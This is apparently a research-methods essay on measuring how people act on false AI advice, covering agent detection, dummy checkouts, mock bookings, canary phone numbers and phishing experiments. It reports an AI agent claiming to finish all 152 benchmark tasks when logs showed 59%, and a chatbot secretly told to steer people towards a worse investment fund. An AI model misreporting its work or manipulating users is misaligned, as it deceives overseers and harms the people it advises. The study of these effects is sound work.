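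- **Typing.** ChatGPT Agent, Comet and OpenAI's Atlas pasted whole blocks of text. Three others typed key by key, but with average gaps of less than ten milliseconds. The students were much slower and less regular, and often pressed one key before releasing the last.
- **Scrolling.** Agents moved down the page in jumps, and some went straight to the item they needed.
- **Pointing.** Some agents jumped directly to the thing they were about to click, without moving the mouse across the page.

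A statistical model that used these behaviours scored 0.999 out of 1 at telling the seven agents and the students apart. A model that used only technical details of the browser, such as screen size and fonts, scored 0.82. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) adds a trap, a button that appears only when the mouse pointer passes over the panel containing it. An agent that reads the page's code may press the button without moving the pointer there.

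*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) also tested programs designed to pass as human, including bots that controlled the computer's own mouse and keyboard. Four statistical models each recognised all 24 human visits, and their only mistakes were between bots and agents. With so few human visits, such a model could still mistake as many as 12% of people for software. The paper treats the timing of requests as an unreliable sign because it is easy to alter.

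I expect these differences to shrink, and a tester shouldn't rely on them too heavily. Claude for Chrome normally filled in a text box in one go, but it pressed keys instead when told to. Some people also look like agents, because phones have no mouse pointer and password managers fill in forms instantly. It's safer to label suspected visits "probably an agent" and report the result with and without them than to delete them.

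Even perfect detection wouldn't settle who acted. If the traveller reads the false answer and tells her agent to claim the refund on that site, she has acted on the advice just as if she had clicked the link herself. If the agent opens the link only to check or summarise it, she hasn't. If one system both gave the address and filled in the form, the test has measured how that system treats its own mistakes, with hardly any human judgement involved. The server log looks the same in all three cases. Only the conversation shows what she asked for, so the tester needs to keep that too. The counting rule should specify how to treat each case.

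A link that contains a participant's personal code also may not load automatically in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT automatically loads only addresses that an independent index of the public web has already recorded. This prevents an attacker from hiding a user's private data in a web address, but a personal code looks like that kind of hidden data. If an address is not in the index, ChatGPT either tries another site or asks the user to approve the link. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to browsing in Atlas and to Deep Research.

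This reduces automatic visits but may also put off people who would have clicked. Hiding the site from OpenAI's crawler makes that problem worse, because ChatGPT then asks users to confirm every link to the site, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*. Testers can avoid the problem by showing the answers in separate software, as long as participants don't paste the link back into ChatGPT.

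### People who act without clicking

A traveller who reads that a certain website handles refunds may search for the site in a new tab instead of clicking the link. The link code then never reaches the server, so she appears in the log as having ignored the advice, even though she acted on it.

People usually seem to act on a chatbot's recommendation without clicking the links in its answer. In the browsing study by Iannelli and Ai, those links accounted for a tiny share of visits to recommended brands. When a person both searched for a brand and visited a retailer's page for it, the search came first 72% of the time. Standard web analytics attributes a visit to the last thing the person clicked, which was typically a search result, so it attributed almost none of these visits to the AI system.

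The extra searches were specific to the brand the system had named. In a comparison within the same answers, searches rose by 4.4 percentage points for recommended brands and by 0.6 points for similar brands that the answer left out. Given the earlier caveats about this study, the exact sizes are less reliable than the pattern. The brands were also real, whereas a false refund site may have no search results.

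A missed click can therefore mean different things. If the traveller searches for the invented site and ends up on the airline's genuine page, the false guidance has done her little harm, and she should not be counted as a victim. If she types the tester's address by hand and leaves off the code, she has followed the advice completely, but a server that rejects every address without a valid code, like the one Wang and colleagues built, would block her visit and fail to record it.

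A tester can still count many of these people. The address should be short enough to type, and it should open the same page with or without the code. If each group in the experiment gets its own site name, a visit without a code still shows which group the visitor came from. Participants can also consent to install a browser extension that records their searches during the test, which is roughly how Iannelli and Ai got their data. However, an extension may remind people that somebody is watching.

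The tester should also keep the full address of every page visited. Iannelli and Ai measured a rise of 0.11 points in retailer visits when they looked for the brand only in the retailer's domain name, and 0.52 points when they also searched the rest of the address, where the product's name usually appears.

People differ a lot in how readily they click. In the same data, 20.7% of ChatGPT users clicked at least one link out of the chat, compared with 9.5% of Gemini users. People who used both systems clicked no more often in one than in the other, so the difference came from who used each system, not from how persuasive its links were. Random assignment removes this kind of bias.

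How a link is displayed also affects whether people click it. Zhuo and colleagues showed some people the full address and others a button or linked text. Phone and computer users were equally likely to click when they could see the address. When a button or text hid it, phone users clicked more than computer users, perhaps because checking a hidden address on a phone means pressing and holding the link. A tester who replaces an address in the adviser's answer should therefore keep the link's original format and record which device each person used.

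### From the click to the login page

Even a click known to come from a person may show only curiosity. In the university data that Hydari and colleagues analysed, an employee could click on a simulated phishing link and later report the same message as suspicious. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* says people commonly open a page to decide whether it is legitimate. A login page tests whether the person trusted the site enough to give it information.

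That study took place at a Swiss company between August and October 2021. Each of 4,554 employees received three simulated phishing emails, at least two weeks apart, with a link to an imitation login page. The company logged clicks and submissions separately, and employees failed a test only if they submitted the form. At least one test was failed by 1,174 employees, or 26%. Most of them were in groups that received training, warnings or rewards during the study, but the failure rate was similar, at 25%, in the group that received none of these.

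The study would have found no effect from training if it had counted only clicks and not form submissions. Among employees who had failed at least one test, those who got immediate training clicked on later emails about as often as those who got none. But only 0.7% of the trained group submitted the form all three times, compared with 7.9% of the untrained group.

In the comparison between training and a warning email, the warned group clicked less than the trained group (6.6% clicked on all three emails, against 12.6%), but the two groups didn't differ reliably in form submissions. A caution added to an AI chatbot's answers could likewise reduce visits without reducing form submissions, or the reverse, so a test would need to count both.

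### Recording a password without receiving it

A tester who collects real passwords puts participants at risk. The safest approach is to build the page so that the password never leaves the participant's browser. When she presses "Log in", the script discards what she typed and sends only her code and the fact that she pressed the button. The tester also has to check that no analytics tool on the page is recording keystrokes. Avoiding keystroke recording conflicts with the checks for AI agents, which depend on typing patterns. In a password box, the script should record at most when keys were pressed and released, not which keys they were.

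Nobody stored what employees typed at the Swiss company, so the researchers couldn't tell real passwords from invented ones. Some people type nonsense into a page they distrust, to see what happens or to annoy whoever is behind it. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* acknowledges that its count of submissions may be too high as a result. *Phishing in Organizations* has the same limitation, for data protection reasons. It's therefore better to describe a figure like 26% as the share of people who submitted something than as the share who gave away their passwords.

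Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz found a way around this in the auction-site experiment described earlier by relying on how the site passed messages between users. When one user asked another a question, the site emailed it to the recipient with a reply button that led to the site's login page and then to a reply form. The site didn't check that the person replying was the original recipient, so anybody who had the email could log in to their own account and answer. The answer went to the user who had asked the question.

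The experiment worked like this:

1. The researchers wrote a question for a user, such as how soon after payment she would ship an item. They sent it from one account of their own to another.
2. The second account received the site's genuine email. The researchers changed the recipient's details to those of the user they wanted to test.
3. They replaced the link behind the button with one that looked wrong but led to the site's real login server. One way was to use the server's numerical address, and another was to register an unfamiliar name that pointed to the same server.
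4. They sent the email to the user with a forged sender, so that it appeared to come from the auction site.
5. If she pressed the button, she logged in at the genuine site and wrote her answer, which arrived in the researchers' first account.

An answer therefore proved that the login was valid, and the password went only to the company that already had it. The researchers could later prove to participants that no one else had received it, which a tester who only promises to delete passwords cannot do.

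The average yield was 11% of users, and the version with an altered site name reached the same rate within 24 hours. The suspicious-looking links produced significantly fewer answers than the genuine link. Leaving out the user's name made no significant difference, even though the site told its users that their name was a sign of a real message.

To meet their accuracy requirement, the experiment had to estimate the success rate of a real attack, not just set an upper or lower bound on it. If 11% were only an upper bound, the true rate could be 10% or almost zero, and if it were only a lower bound, the true rate could be 12% or 60%. In either case, the auction site couldn't tell how serious its problem was.

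The simpler versions of the experiment gave upper bounds on the share of users a real attack would fool. In one, the sender was forged but the link was plainly genuine. A careful user who inspected the link would see the real site's name and might answer, though she would have ignored an actual attack. The version with the disguised link was meant to remove this difference by showing the user the same forged sender and suspicious link as in a real attack. The argument holds only if suspicious users accept a disguised link to the real site exactly as often as a malicious one.

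I don't think the design fully avoids the problem. Users who clicked saw the genuine login page, whereas a criminal's imitation may contain mistakes that they would notice. Using the genuine page therefore pushes the measured rate up. The researchers also missed anyone who logged in but never sent an answer, which pushes the rate down. The two errors partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much. The 11% is still a good estimate for this kind of attack on these users in 2005.

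Copying the design for AI advice would be difficult even on a site with a similar message system, because a modern browser would normally warn the user when a login server appears under the wrong name. The natural alternative is to work with a partner that can check the password. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz describe an earlier experiment by Jagatic and colleagues in which the participants' own organisation did this. More than 80% of recipients followed a link that seemed to come from a friend, and over 70% went on to enter their login details. In a control group, where the message came from a stranger who appeared to belong to the same organisation, 15% entered valid login details.

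For the refund site, the partner would be the airline. The traveller would follow the false address to a login page that the airline runs and log in. The airline would then tell the tester only that the person with code k7m2q had logged in. An airline may well refuse to take part in a study of how customers fall for fake airline websites.

A tester without a partner can give each participant a made-up booking reference at the start to treat as their own. The page checks in the participant's browser whether what they type matches that reference, and reports only the result. This separates real attempts from nonsense without putting anyone's account at risk. But people are probably less protective of a reference that a researcher invented than of their own password, so the measured rate is likely to be too high.

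## Dummy checkouts and simulated bookings

A login page tests whether people trust a site with their information. To find out whether they will buy what an adviser recommends, a tester can build a *dummy checkout*, a shop that takes participants through a purchase without charging them. A simulated booking does the same for a train seat or hotel room.

Suppose a UK traveller is about to visit Japan, and the adviser tells her that her phone charger will burn out there unless she buys a voltage converter. This is false, because almost all phone chargers work on Japan's 100 volts. The answer links to a shop that sells a converter for £15, and the tester's software replaces that link with one to a dummy shop.

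### Six steps of a purchase that charges no one

1. **Product page.** The traveller sees a picture of the converter, its price and an "Add to basket" button. The page shouldn't repeat the warning about burnt-out chargers, or the test will measure the page's persuasion as well as the adviser's.
2. **Basket.** She sees the total, including delivery. If a delivery charge first appeared at the end, some people would leave because of the charge and not because they doubted the advice.
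3. **Delivery details.** Real shops ask for a name and address, so the dummy shop needs the same boxes. The code in the traveller's link already identifies her, so the page can discard what she types.
4. **Card fields.** She enters a card number, an expiry date and a security code.
5. **Final button.** The best label is "Pay £15". Someone who presses "Continue" may expect another page before she pays.
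6. **Closing message.** She reads what will happen next.

Each step is logged, which gives the tester a funnel like the one for the £15 refund fee.

The message at the end of a dummy checkout is hard to get right. If a traveller orders a converter on an AI adviser's recommendation, "Thank you for your order" keeps the test hidden but leaves her waiting for a parcel. "Sorry, this item is out of stock" may lead her to buy one from a real shop, because she still believes the adviser. "Your payment failed" may prompt her to try another card.

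The alternative is to tell her immediately that this was a test, that she hasn't paid anything and that her charger will work in Japan. This avoids all three problems, but the tester can't find out whether she would have cancelled. Telling her immediately is the best choice unless the study needs to measure cancellations.

### Where to stop

The tester can end the purchase before the final button. Stopping later in the checkout gives better evidence that the participant was willing to pay, but exposes more of her data.

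| Stopping point | What it shows | Data at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the card fields, at "Continue to payment" | She is interested at this price | Name and address, if the page keeps them |
| First entry in the card-number box | She has started to pay | Part or all of the card number, inside her browser |
| Card number passes a format check in the browser | She has entered a complete, plausible number | The full card number, inside her browser |
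| Final button | She has agreed to pay, as far as she knows | All her card details, inside her browser |

Reaching the payment page is weak evidence that a traveller means to book, because people often go that far just to see the total. Starting to enter a card number is better evidence, since she has probably fetched her card. But some browsers store card details and fill in the whole number, so the script has to react to any change in the box, not just to a key press. A page that stops her as soon as she touches the card box will also look odd.

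The format check excludes people who type nonsense to see what happens. The final button matters because it gives people one more chance to back out, and in the invented funnel a quarter of those who submitted their details never confirmed the payment.

Even pressing the final button shows only that she would pay £15. Her willingness to pay, the most she would give for the converter, could be £16 or £60. The tester can learn more by randomly assigning people different prices. If 12% buy at £5, 9% at £15 and 2% at £40, few people took the warning seriously enough to spend much on a converter.

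If a test needs participants to use their own cards, the checkout should usually end before the card fields. To count presses of the final button, it's safer to have participants pay from a balance the study gives them instead of a card.

### The check digit and the rules on card data

The format check relies on the last digit of a card number, which the card issuer calculates from the others. The method, known as the Luhn algorithm, is part of the international standard for card numbers (ISO/IEC 7812):

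1. Starting from the right, double every second digit, beginning with the one next to the check digit.
2. If a doubled digit is more than 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits, including those that stayed the same. The total must be a multiple of 10.

Developers use the number 4111 1111 1111 1111 for testing. The doubled digits are the 4, which becomes 8, and seven of the 1s, which become 2s and add up to 14. The other eight 1s add 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes. Changing any single digit makes it fail.

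The browser can do this sum itself and report only "pass" or "fail" to the tester, without sending the card number. But a pass doesn't show that the card exists, that it belongs to the participant or that the account has any money in it. About one in ten random numbers will pass, and so will a sample number that a suspicious participant copies from the internet.

Keeping the number inside the browser also protects it less than it seems to, as the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) makes clear. The standard bans merchants from keeping a card's security code after the bank has authorised a payment, even in encrypted form. It also lets merchants fill in a shorter security questionnaire, called SAQ A, if they leave all card handling to an approved payment company.

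According to PCI SSC, the council that publishes the standard, a shop could qualify under version 3 only if every payment page in the customer's browser came directly from the approved company. The shop could send customers to that company's website or embed the company's page in a frame. PCI SSC (2016) added that the shop could still show its own unrelated content, as long as every element of the payment page came from the approved company's frame.

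PCI SSC's *FAQ Clarifies New SAQ A Eligibility Criteria for E-Commerce Merchants* sets out a condition that took effect on 1 April 2025. Merchants must confirm that scripts, the small programs that run on a web page, can't be used to attack their site. They can protect the page themselves or get confirmation from the payment company that its embedded form includes protection. *PCI SSC Clarifies Obligations for Ecommerce Merchants That Outsource Payment Card Processing* (2025), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the condition doesn't apply to merchants that redirect customers to an approved company's site.

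Card brands enforce the standard through merchants' contracts with banks, so it may not formally bind a tester who never takes a payment. But a dummy checkout with its own card fields carries the same danger as a real one, because it puts a real card number on a page where an analytics tool or chat widget could read it. At a minimum, the tester should remove all outside scripts from that page.

A real payment company's embedded form would keep the card number off the tester's page, but the company would receive it. The tester would see only what the company chose to share about activity inside the form. Payment companies offer test modes that charge nobody, but these are meant for sample numbers, not customers' real cards.

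### What a dummy payment leaves out

Unlike a real purchase, a dummy checkout takes no money from the participant. How much this matters depends on whether she believes the shop is real. If she does, pressing "Pay £15" is as serious a decision as it would be in any other shop. If she knows the purchase is simulated, she gives up nothing by pressing it, and her choice is closer to an answer on a questionnaire.

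A dummy checkout leaves out the bank's confirmation step, even for participants who believe the shop is real. For some online payments, the bank asks the customer to approve the amount in its app, and often shows the name of the company receiving it. Some people give up at this point, and others notice a name they don't recognise. Counting presses of the final button therefore overstates how many payments would go through. The tester shouldn't try to fix this by imitating the bank's request, because that would mean posing as a bank and teaching people to approve payments they ought to question.

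A real buyer can also change her mind. In the UK, shoppers can usually cancel an online order within 14 days of receiving it. A tester who waits a week for cancellations would still miss people who cancel later, after a friend tells them that the converter was unnecessary. Others would never find out, because a traveller whose charger works with the converter in Japan may conclude that the adviser was right.

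### A budget and one real decision

The tester can restore some of the missing cost by giving people money to spend. Suppose each participant gets £20 and makes ten decisions about travel purchases, each after reading an answer from the adviser. The software then picks one decision at random and carries it out. If the participant chose to buy the converter in that decision, she receives it and the remaining £5. If she chose to buy nothing, she keeps the £20.

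With 300 participants, carrying out only the decision the software picks costs at most £6,000, whereas giving everyone a separate £20 for each decision would cost £60,000. It should still encourage honest choices, because a participant has no reason to buy something she doesn't want. If the software doesn't pick her decision about the converter, her choice makes no difference, and if it does, she pays the full £15.

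However, this argument doesn't cover the effort people put into checking advice, which is a serious problem in a test of false guidance. Spending five minutes looking up whether a charger works in Japan may be worth it to avoid wasting £15 on a converter, but if the decision has only a one-in-ten chance of counting, the search would save £1.50 on average. Participants may therefore check less than real shoppers do, and the test would overstate uptake. Researchers can reduce this problem by using fewer decisions, or remove it by using only one.

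People may also spend a gift more freely than their own earnings. And if the random draw picks a purchase based on false advice, the tester has to sell somebody a useless converter. The tester should complete the sale as promised, then explain the mistake and refund the £15. The tester should not mention the refund beforehand.

A variant is to choose participants at random instead of decisions, as in the lottery that Maier and colleagues used for their donation experiment.

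In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, every participant's choice was meant to take effect. The books cost between $2.99 and $10, with an average of $7.40, so the roughly two-thirds of people who took a dollar instead gave up something that sold for several times as much. Picking a product after talking to an AI model is therefore weak evidence of what someone would pay for it.

The researchers found that they couldn't deliver the e-books, so anyone who had kept one got its retail price in cash instead. They say they learned of the problem only after collecting the data, so it couldn't have affected anyone's choice. If participants had known they would get cash, almost everyone would have "kept" a book, because doing so paid at least $2.99 and refusing paid $1. Before anyone makes a choice, testers should check that they can deliver every promised item.

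### Chatbots that recommend the worse fund

The experiment closest to a test of false guidance with money at stake is an investment study by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants received an income of 100 units in each of six rounds. They first decided how much to invest each round, then made a single choice between two virtual funds that followed the same imaginary share index. The researchers paid each participant according to how that choice turned out.

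The funds differed only in their fees. Fund A took 2 units from each investment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%. For someone who invests all 100 units each round, the comparison is:

- Fund A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18
- Fund B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18

The index multiplies both figures by the same amount, so Fund B pays this person more whatever happens to share prices. Fund A is better for anyone who invests 66 units or fewer. One choice is always wrong, even for people who like risk, so this is a much cleaner test than most investment questions.

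Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. Others had to exchange at least one message with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had secretly told to promote one of the funds. The share choosing the better fund rose to 87.2% when the chatbot promoted that fund and fell to 34.4% when it promoted the worse one.

About 66% of people chose the worse fund after the chatbot recommended it, compared with 36% of people who got no advice. The advice raised that share by about 30 percentage points, so reporting 66% as the harm it caused would more than double the real figure.

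Warning people about a conflict of interest made almost no difference. Some participants learned that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant playing the bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice. Their results were 90.0% and 35.2%. Human advisers who earned a commission had less influence. When they promoted the worse fund, 48.8% of people still chose the better one.

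Participants had a small amount of real money at stake, with every 400 units worth £1. With average growth in the index, the worse fund cost someone who invested everything about 6 pence. For other amounts, the average loss ranged from almost nothing to just under 9 pence, and even the strongest possible growth in the index would have raised the loss to only about 13 pence. Anyone who suspected the chatbot therefore had little reason to do the sums. People might check a £15 purchase more carefully, so the 30-point fall may not carry over.

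The chatbot also had both sets of fees and the amount the participant had invested, so it wasn't mistaken in the way that an adviser with a made-up refund line is. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a capable model that has been told to argue for a bad choice. Greubel and colleagues excluded people who twice answered a question about the instructions incorrectly, and those people might have been easier to mislead.

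### Review summaries and imaginary purchases

The evidence on AI review summaries is much weaker. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that 26.42% of AI summaries of product reviews changed the sentiment of the original text. They then asked people about buying the products.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms, although both the university and the paper describe it as "32% more likely".

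This measures what people said they would do, and neither account mentions anybody spending money. The researchers also picked summaries that had drastically changed the tone, for instance from negative to positive. Most summaries don't do this, so their average effect on shoppers is probably much smaller. In the published peer reviews of the paper by Alessa and colleagues, the handling editor referred to a "decision making" pilot study, which suggests that the purchase experiment was added late.

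The design may have left out the option of buying nothing. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, participants chose between two manufacturers of each product, and the AI had made the review of one of them more positive. If participants had to pick one, 52% is about what chance would produce, and 84% shows which product they preferred, not whether they would have bought either. A dummy shop avoids this problem if people can leave without buying.

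An older experiment has the same limitation. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) used a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 to steer people towards one of two products before a hypothetical purchase. They estimate that about 36% of people would have switched products if the assistant had favoured the other one. About 61% noticed the steering, but it still shifted their choices by roughly 30 points. The researchers told the assistant not to lie, so its advice was biased rather than false.

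### Bookings are easy to undo

Hotels often let guests cancel for free until shortly before they arrive. A traveller can reserve three rooms in different parts of Tokyo and cancel two of them a month later. A booking like this is therefore weak evidence that she has committed to anything.

A simulated booking is more realistic when real bookings require no payment up front, but the number of bookings is then a weaker measure of harm. Suppose the adviser wrongly says that a hotel runs a free airport bus all night. The traveller loses nothing by reserving a room there. She loses money if she keeps the booking past the cancellation deadline, and she may have to pay for a taxi when she lands at midnight. The most useful count is the number of bookings still in place when free cancellation ends.

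A tester could make real reservations and cancel them, but until it is cancelled, each one holds a room that somebody else may want. If 40 participants reserve rooms for the same night at a 40-room hotel, the hotel has none left. It turns away real guests and may not fill the rooms after the cancellations.

| Stand-in | What it can record | Cost to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Mock booking site | Every step up to confirmation, and cancellation if the site allows it | None |
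| Temporary hold on a real room or seat | Whether she reserves it, and whether she comes back to confirm | The room or seat is off sale during the hold |
| Refundable booking that the hotel honours | Whether she keeps the booking past the deadline, and even whether she arrives | The room is off sale until she cancels |

A mock booking site is the right default because it can't inconvenience a hotel. However, a traveller who believes the booking is real might buy a non-refundable flight to go with it, so the tester has to reveal the test quickly. That makes it difficult to observe cancellations over several weeks.

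With a temporary hold, the hotel or airline reserves a place for perhaps an hour or a day and releases it unless the traveller confirms. The tester needs the company's agreement, and holds work best on quiet dates, when the place would probably have stayed empty. Returning to confirm is a stronger sign of commitment than the first click, and the tester can stop the traveller at that point and explain the test.

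The honoured booking is closest to reality. The tester arranges a set of refundable rooms with a hotel in advance and pays for any that the hotel can't resell. Participants who still want their rooms can use them. The tester must correct the false claim about the airport bus well before free cancellation ends, so that nobody pays because of it. The test therefore can't count the people who would have missed the deadline. The closest measure is how many still have a booking just before the correction.

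### Logging a mock booking

A mock booking site needs a log that records more than which pages people opened. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful model. Its six imitation websites, including one for rail tickets and one for hotel searches, were built to test AI agents that operate a browser, but the same kind of log would work for studying people.

The page logs a named event, with its details, for each meaningful action a visitor takes. In one rail task, the agent must buy an economy ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg. It passes only if the log contains seven events: choosing the departure city, the destination, the date, the train and the fare, adding the ticket to the basket, and submitting a successful payment. The payment is simulated and the cards are fake. The hotel example ends when the search results appear, so a tester would have to add the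 booking steps.

Details such as the fare matter when the advice is specific. Suppose an adviser falsely claims that economy tickets can be exchanged for free. A traveller who doubts this and pays extra for a flexible ticket has completed a purchase but rejected the advice. If researchers logged only payments, they would count her as having followed it. In the rail task, an agent that picks the wrong fare fails even if it meets the other six conditions.

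A tester would need to change some of the rules, because people browse more than the tasks were designed for. By default, a condition is met if a matching event occurs at any time. A traveller who clicked on the economy fare, changed her mind and bought a flexible ticket would still meet the condition for choosing economy. Emelyanov and colleagues use the last recorded value for quantities, such as the number of tickets, and a tester should do the same for fares and dates. Their rules also don't depend on the order of events, so the tester needs timestamps to tell whether someone who cancelled a booking later made it again.

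The log records the same event whether a visitor picks a date from a calendar or types it, which helps when some participants use phones and others use computers. The sites also log individual key presses, and a tester should switch this off for names and card details.

The log is useful because agents' own reports can be wrong. One combination of model and software reported finishing all 152 tasks, but according to the log it had finished only 59% of them. Other agents completed tasks without reporting it, and people's reports can also err in both directions.

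Two other features suit agents better than people. Emelyanov and colleagues removed brand names so that agents couldn't rely on their memory of famous websites, but a person may distrust a travel site with no name, so the tester should invent one. The sites also store baskets and logins in the visitor's browser, and a task can't continue in a second browser session. A traveller who booked on her laptop and tried to cancel from her phone three days later would find no booking there. To count cancellations, the tester has to store bookings on the server and email each participant a link to their booking.

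## Monitored telephone numbers

Wrong telephone numbers from AI systems have already cost people money. The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes how Alex Rivlin looked for a shuttle to his cruise ship. He couldn't find a customer service number in Royal Caribbean's app, so he searched Google and called a number in the AI Overview, the AI-written answer Google shows with some searches. The person who answered knew the prices and pickup points for the shuttles in Venice, and Rivlin gave his card details and agreed to pay $768. The next day he found two bogus charges, so he cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

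The reporter found that Google and ChatGPT gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. Scammers post such numbers under a company's name on review sites and message boards, where search engines and chatbots find them. In a later press release on Business Wire, the AI security company Aurascape reported the same problem with airlines. An AI assistant gave a scammer's number as the official Emirates reservations line, and a separate question about British Airways produced the same number. Aurascape has a commercial interest in the problem, but its findings match the Post's.

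Other wrong numbers belong to private people. Guo's *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, a Slovenian translation of her 2026 report for MIT Technology Review, describes what happened to Daniel Abraham, an Israeli software engineer. A stranger asked him on WhatsApp for help with an account at the payment app PayBox, because Google's chatbot Gemini had given out his number as PayBox's support line. PayBox doesn't offer support on WhatsApp.

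Fernando, a Spanish engineer, received at least eight such calls and messages between August and October, according to La Nación's *El extraño caso del hombre*. One person wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, another asked about an order of mangoes, and a third wanted to know where to take a car for cleaning. Most of those who told him where they had found the number said they got it from Gemini, and one had used ChatGPT.

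These cases don't show how common the mistake is, but Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a test by a marketing agency, suggests it is very common. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode each gave a number at least 97% of the time when asked for one. If 36% of a tester's own questions produced a wrong number, about 560 conversations would be enough for 200 people to receive one, compared with the 21,000 needed if the mistake were as rare as harmful replies in the British trial. But some incorrect numbers could be old lines or belong to other departments, so the share that would harm a caller may be much smaller.

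### How a canary number works

A *canary number* is a telephone number that the tester controls and uses only to record calls. It can be a rented number that connects to a computer program instead of a telephone. On the refund line, it would work like this:

1. The adviser gives the traveller a wrong number, and the tester's software replaces it with the canary number before she reads the answer.
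2. She calls. The program logs the number she dialled, the time and, unless she withholds it, her own number.
3. A recording says: "You have reached the refund line. To claim for a cancelled flight, press 4."
4. If she presses 4, the recording asks for her booking reference. The program logs that she has pressed a key, but not which one.
5. The recording tells her that this was a test and gives her the airline's real number.

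The software has to recognise any telephone number, because the adviser may give a different wrong number each time. Gemini gave Abraham a third person's number when he asked how to contact PayBox, and it gave Guo the number of a credit card company that works with PayBox when she asked.

The count is most reliable when each participant gets a different canary number, because the tester can then trace a call to the right answer even if the traveller withholds her number or borrows a telephone. The tester can reuse numbers during the study. If a study has 1,000 participants, 20 join each day and each number is reused after ten days, 200 numbers are enough. Each number stays with one person for three days and then lies idle for a week, so that late calls don't count towards the next person.

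Testers can save money by using one number per condition, such as one for confident answers and another for hesitant ones. The log still shows which kind of answer led to each call. But testers have to rely on callers' own numbers to tell whether ten calls came from ten people or one, and some callers will withhold theirs.

When each participant has a separate number, misdialling one digit can record the wrong person as having called, for example if one participant's number ends in 412 and another's in 413. The tester can prevent this within a block of 1,000 consecutive numbers by using only the 100 whose last three digits add up to a multiple of 10, such as 415 and 424. Changing any one of those three digits gives a sum that isn't a multiple of 10, so misdialling one of them can't reach another participant's line. The check digit on a payment card works in a similar way.

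A traveller who misdials may reach a stranger, and her call won't appear in the log even though she acted on the advice. Showing the number as a tappable link prevents most of these errors, but this is suitable only if the adviser's own answer would also have shown it that way.

### What each stage of a call shows

The greeting tells callers what they have reached, so somebody who meant to call a dentist will hear "refund line" and hang up, while the traveller has a reason to press 4. Asking for 4 instead of 1 also helps exclude people who press 1 on any menu out of habit.

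| What the log shows | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A call reached the number | She dialled it | A misdial, an automated call, or a call for an earlier owner |
| The caller stayed to the end of the greeting | She heard that this was a refund line and still wanted it | An automated call playing its own message, or a phone left on |
| The caller pressed 4 | She wants to claim a refund | A suspicious caller exploring the menu |
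| The caller began to enter a reference | She was willing to give the line some information | A made-up reference |

Some people will stay on the line without pressing anything because they expect a person to answer. The tester should report calls with no keypress separately, since they can't tell from the log whether the caller was waiting or had put the phone down on a table.

The right stage to count depends on who would have answered the adviser's original number. For a scammer's number, the last row is closest to the harm. If the number belongs to somebody like Fernando, nobody would have asked for the caller's details, and the only harm is that the call wastes her time and his. If nobody owns the number, she would have heard an error message and perhaps looked for another number. A recorded menu that asks for a booking reference imitates only the scammer's line, so reporting how many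 people gave details would exaggerate the danger of the other two kinds of wrong number. The tester should therefore record each number the software replaced.

Counting only voice calls may give too low a count. The first three people who contacted Fernando wrote to him on WhatsApp, and so did the stranger who contacted Abraham. A traveller with a wrong number may text it before calling, so the canary number should accept messages on any service where the number it replaces would appear to accept them. The program should log that a message arrived and discard the contents, which may be private. One of Fernando's messages came with a woman's name and photograph and asked about an intimate medical treatment.

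### A simulated telephone scam on 3,000 staff

The experiment closest to a canary number comes from phishing research and didn't involve AI advice. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), Tu, Doupé and colleagues called the work telephones of 3,000 Arizona State University staff during one week in March 2017. They randomly divided the staff, who didn't know about the study, into ten groups of 300 and varied the calls by area code, voice, supposed caller and story.

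Anyone who answered heard a recording. In seven groups, the speaker claimed to be from the IRS, the US tax authority. Six of these groups heard a threat of a lawsuit, and the seventh heard about an unclaimed tax return. In the other three groups, the speaker claimed to be from "W-2 Administration", an invented university office named after a US tax form. These groups heard either that their pay depended on updating their tax details or that they had earned a bonus. The university's real human resources department had objected to the use of its name.

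Listeners had to press 1 to continue, which reduced random key presses and excluded the answering machines that picked up the vast majority of the calls. A second recording then asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number, which criminals can use to commit identity fraud. The system recorded only whether the person pressed any digit. One of the researchers then explained in his own voice that the call was a test, and another recording asked whether the scam had been convincing.

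The share of people who "fell for it" depends heavily on the counting rule:

| Counting rule | People | Share of the 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed 1 after the first recording | 256 | 8.53% |
| Entered at least one digit when asked for the last four | 148 | 4.93% |
| Entered a digit and did not later say they were unconvinced | 111 | 3.70% |
| Said that the scam had convinced them | 35 | 1.17% |

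Tu and colleagues used the third rule and called these people "possibly tricked". They subtracted the 37 people who said they were unconvinced from the 148 who had entered a digit. (The text of the paper once gives 27 instead of 37, and the table for the ten groups adds up to 110, because it lists one unconvinced person too many in one group.)

The 111 include 76 people who never answered the question. If they were like the people who did, about half of them were convinced, which would bring the total to roughly 72 people, or 2.4%. But they may well have been different. The researchers suspect that people were reluctant to explain why they had believed the scam just after learning they had fallen for it. Some who said they were unconvinced may also have been embarrassed to admit otherwise. The true figure probably lies between 1.2% and 4.9%, and the experiment doesn't allow a much narrower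 estimate.

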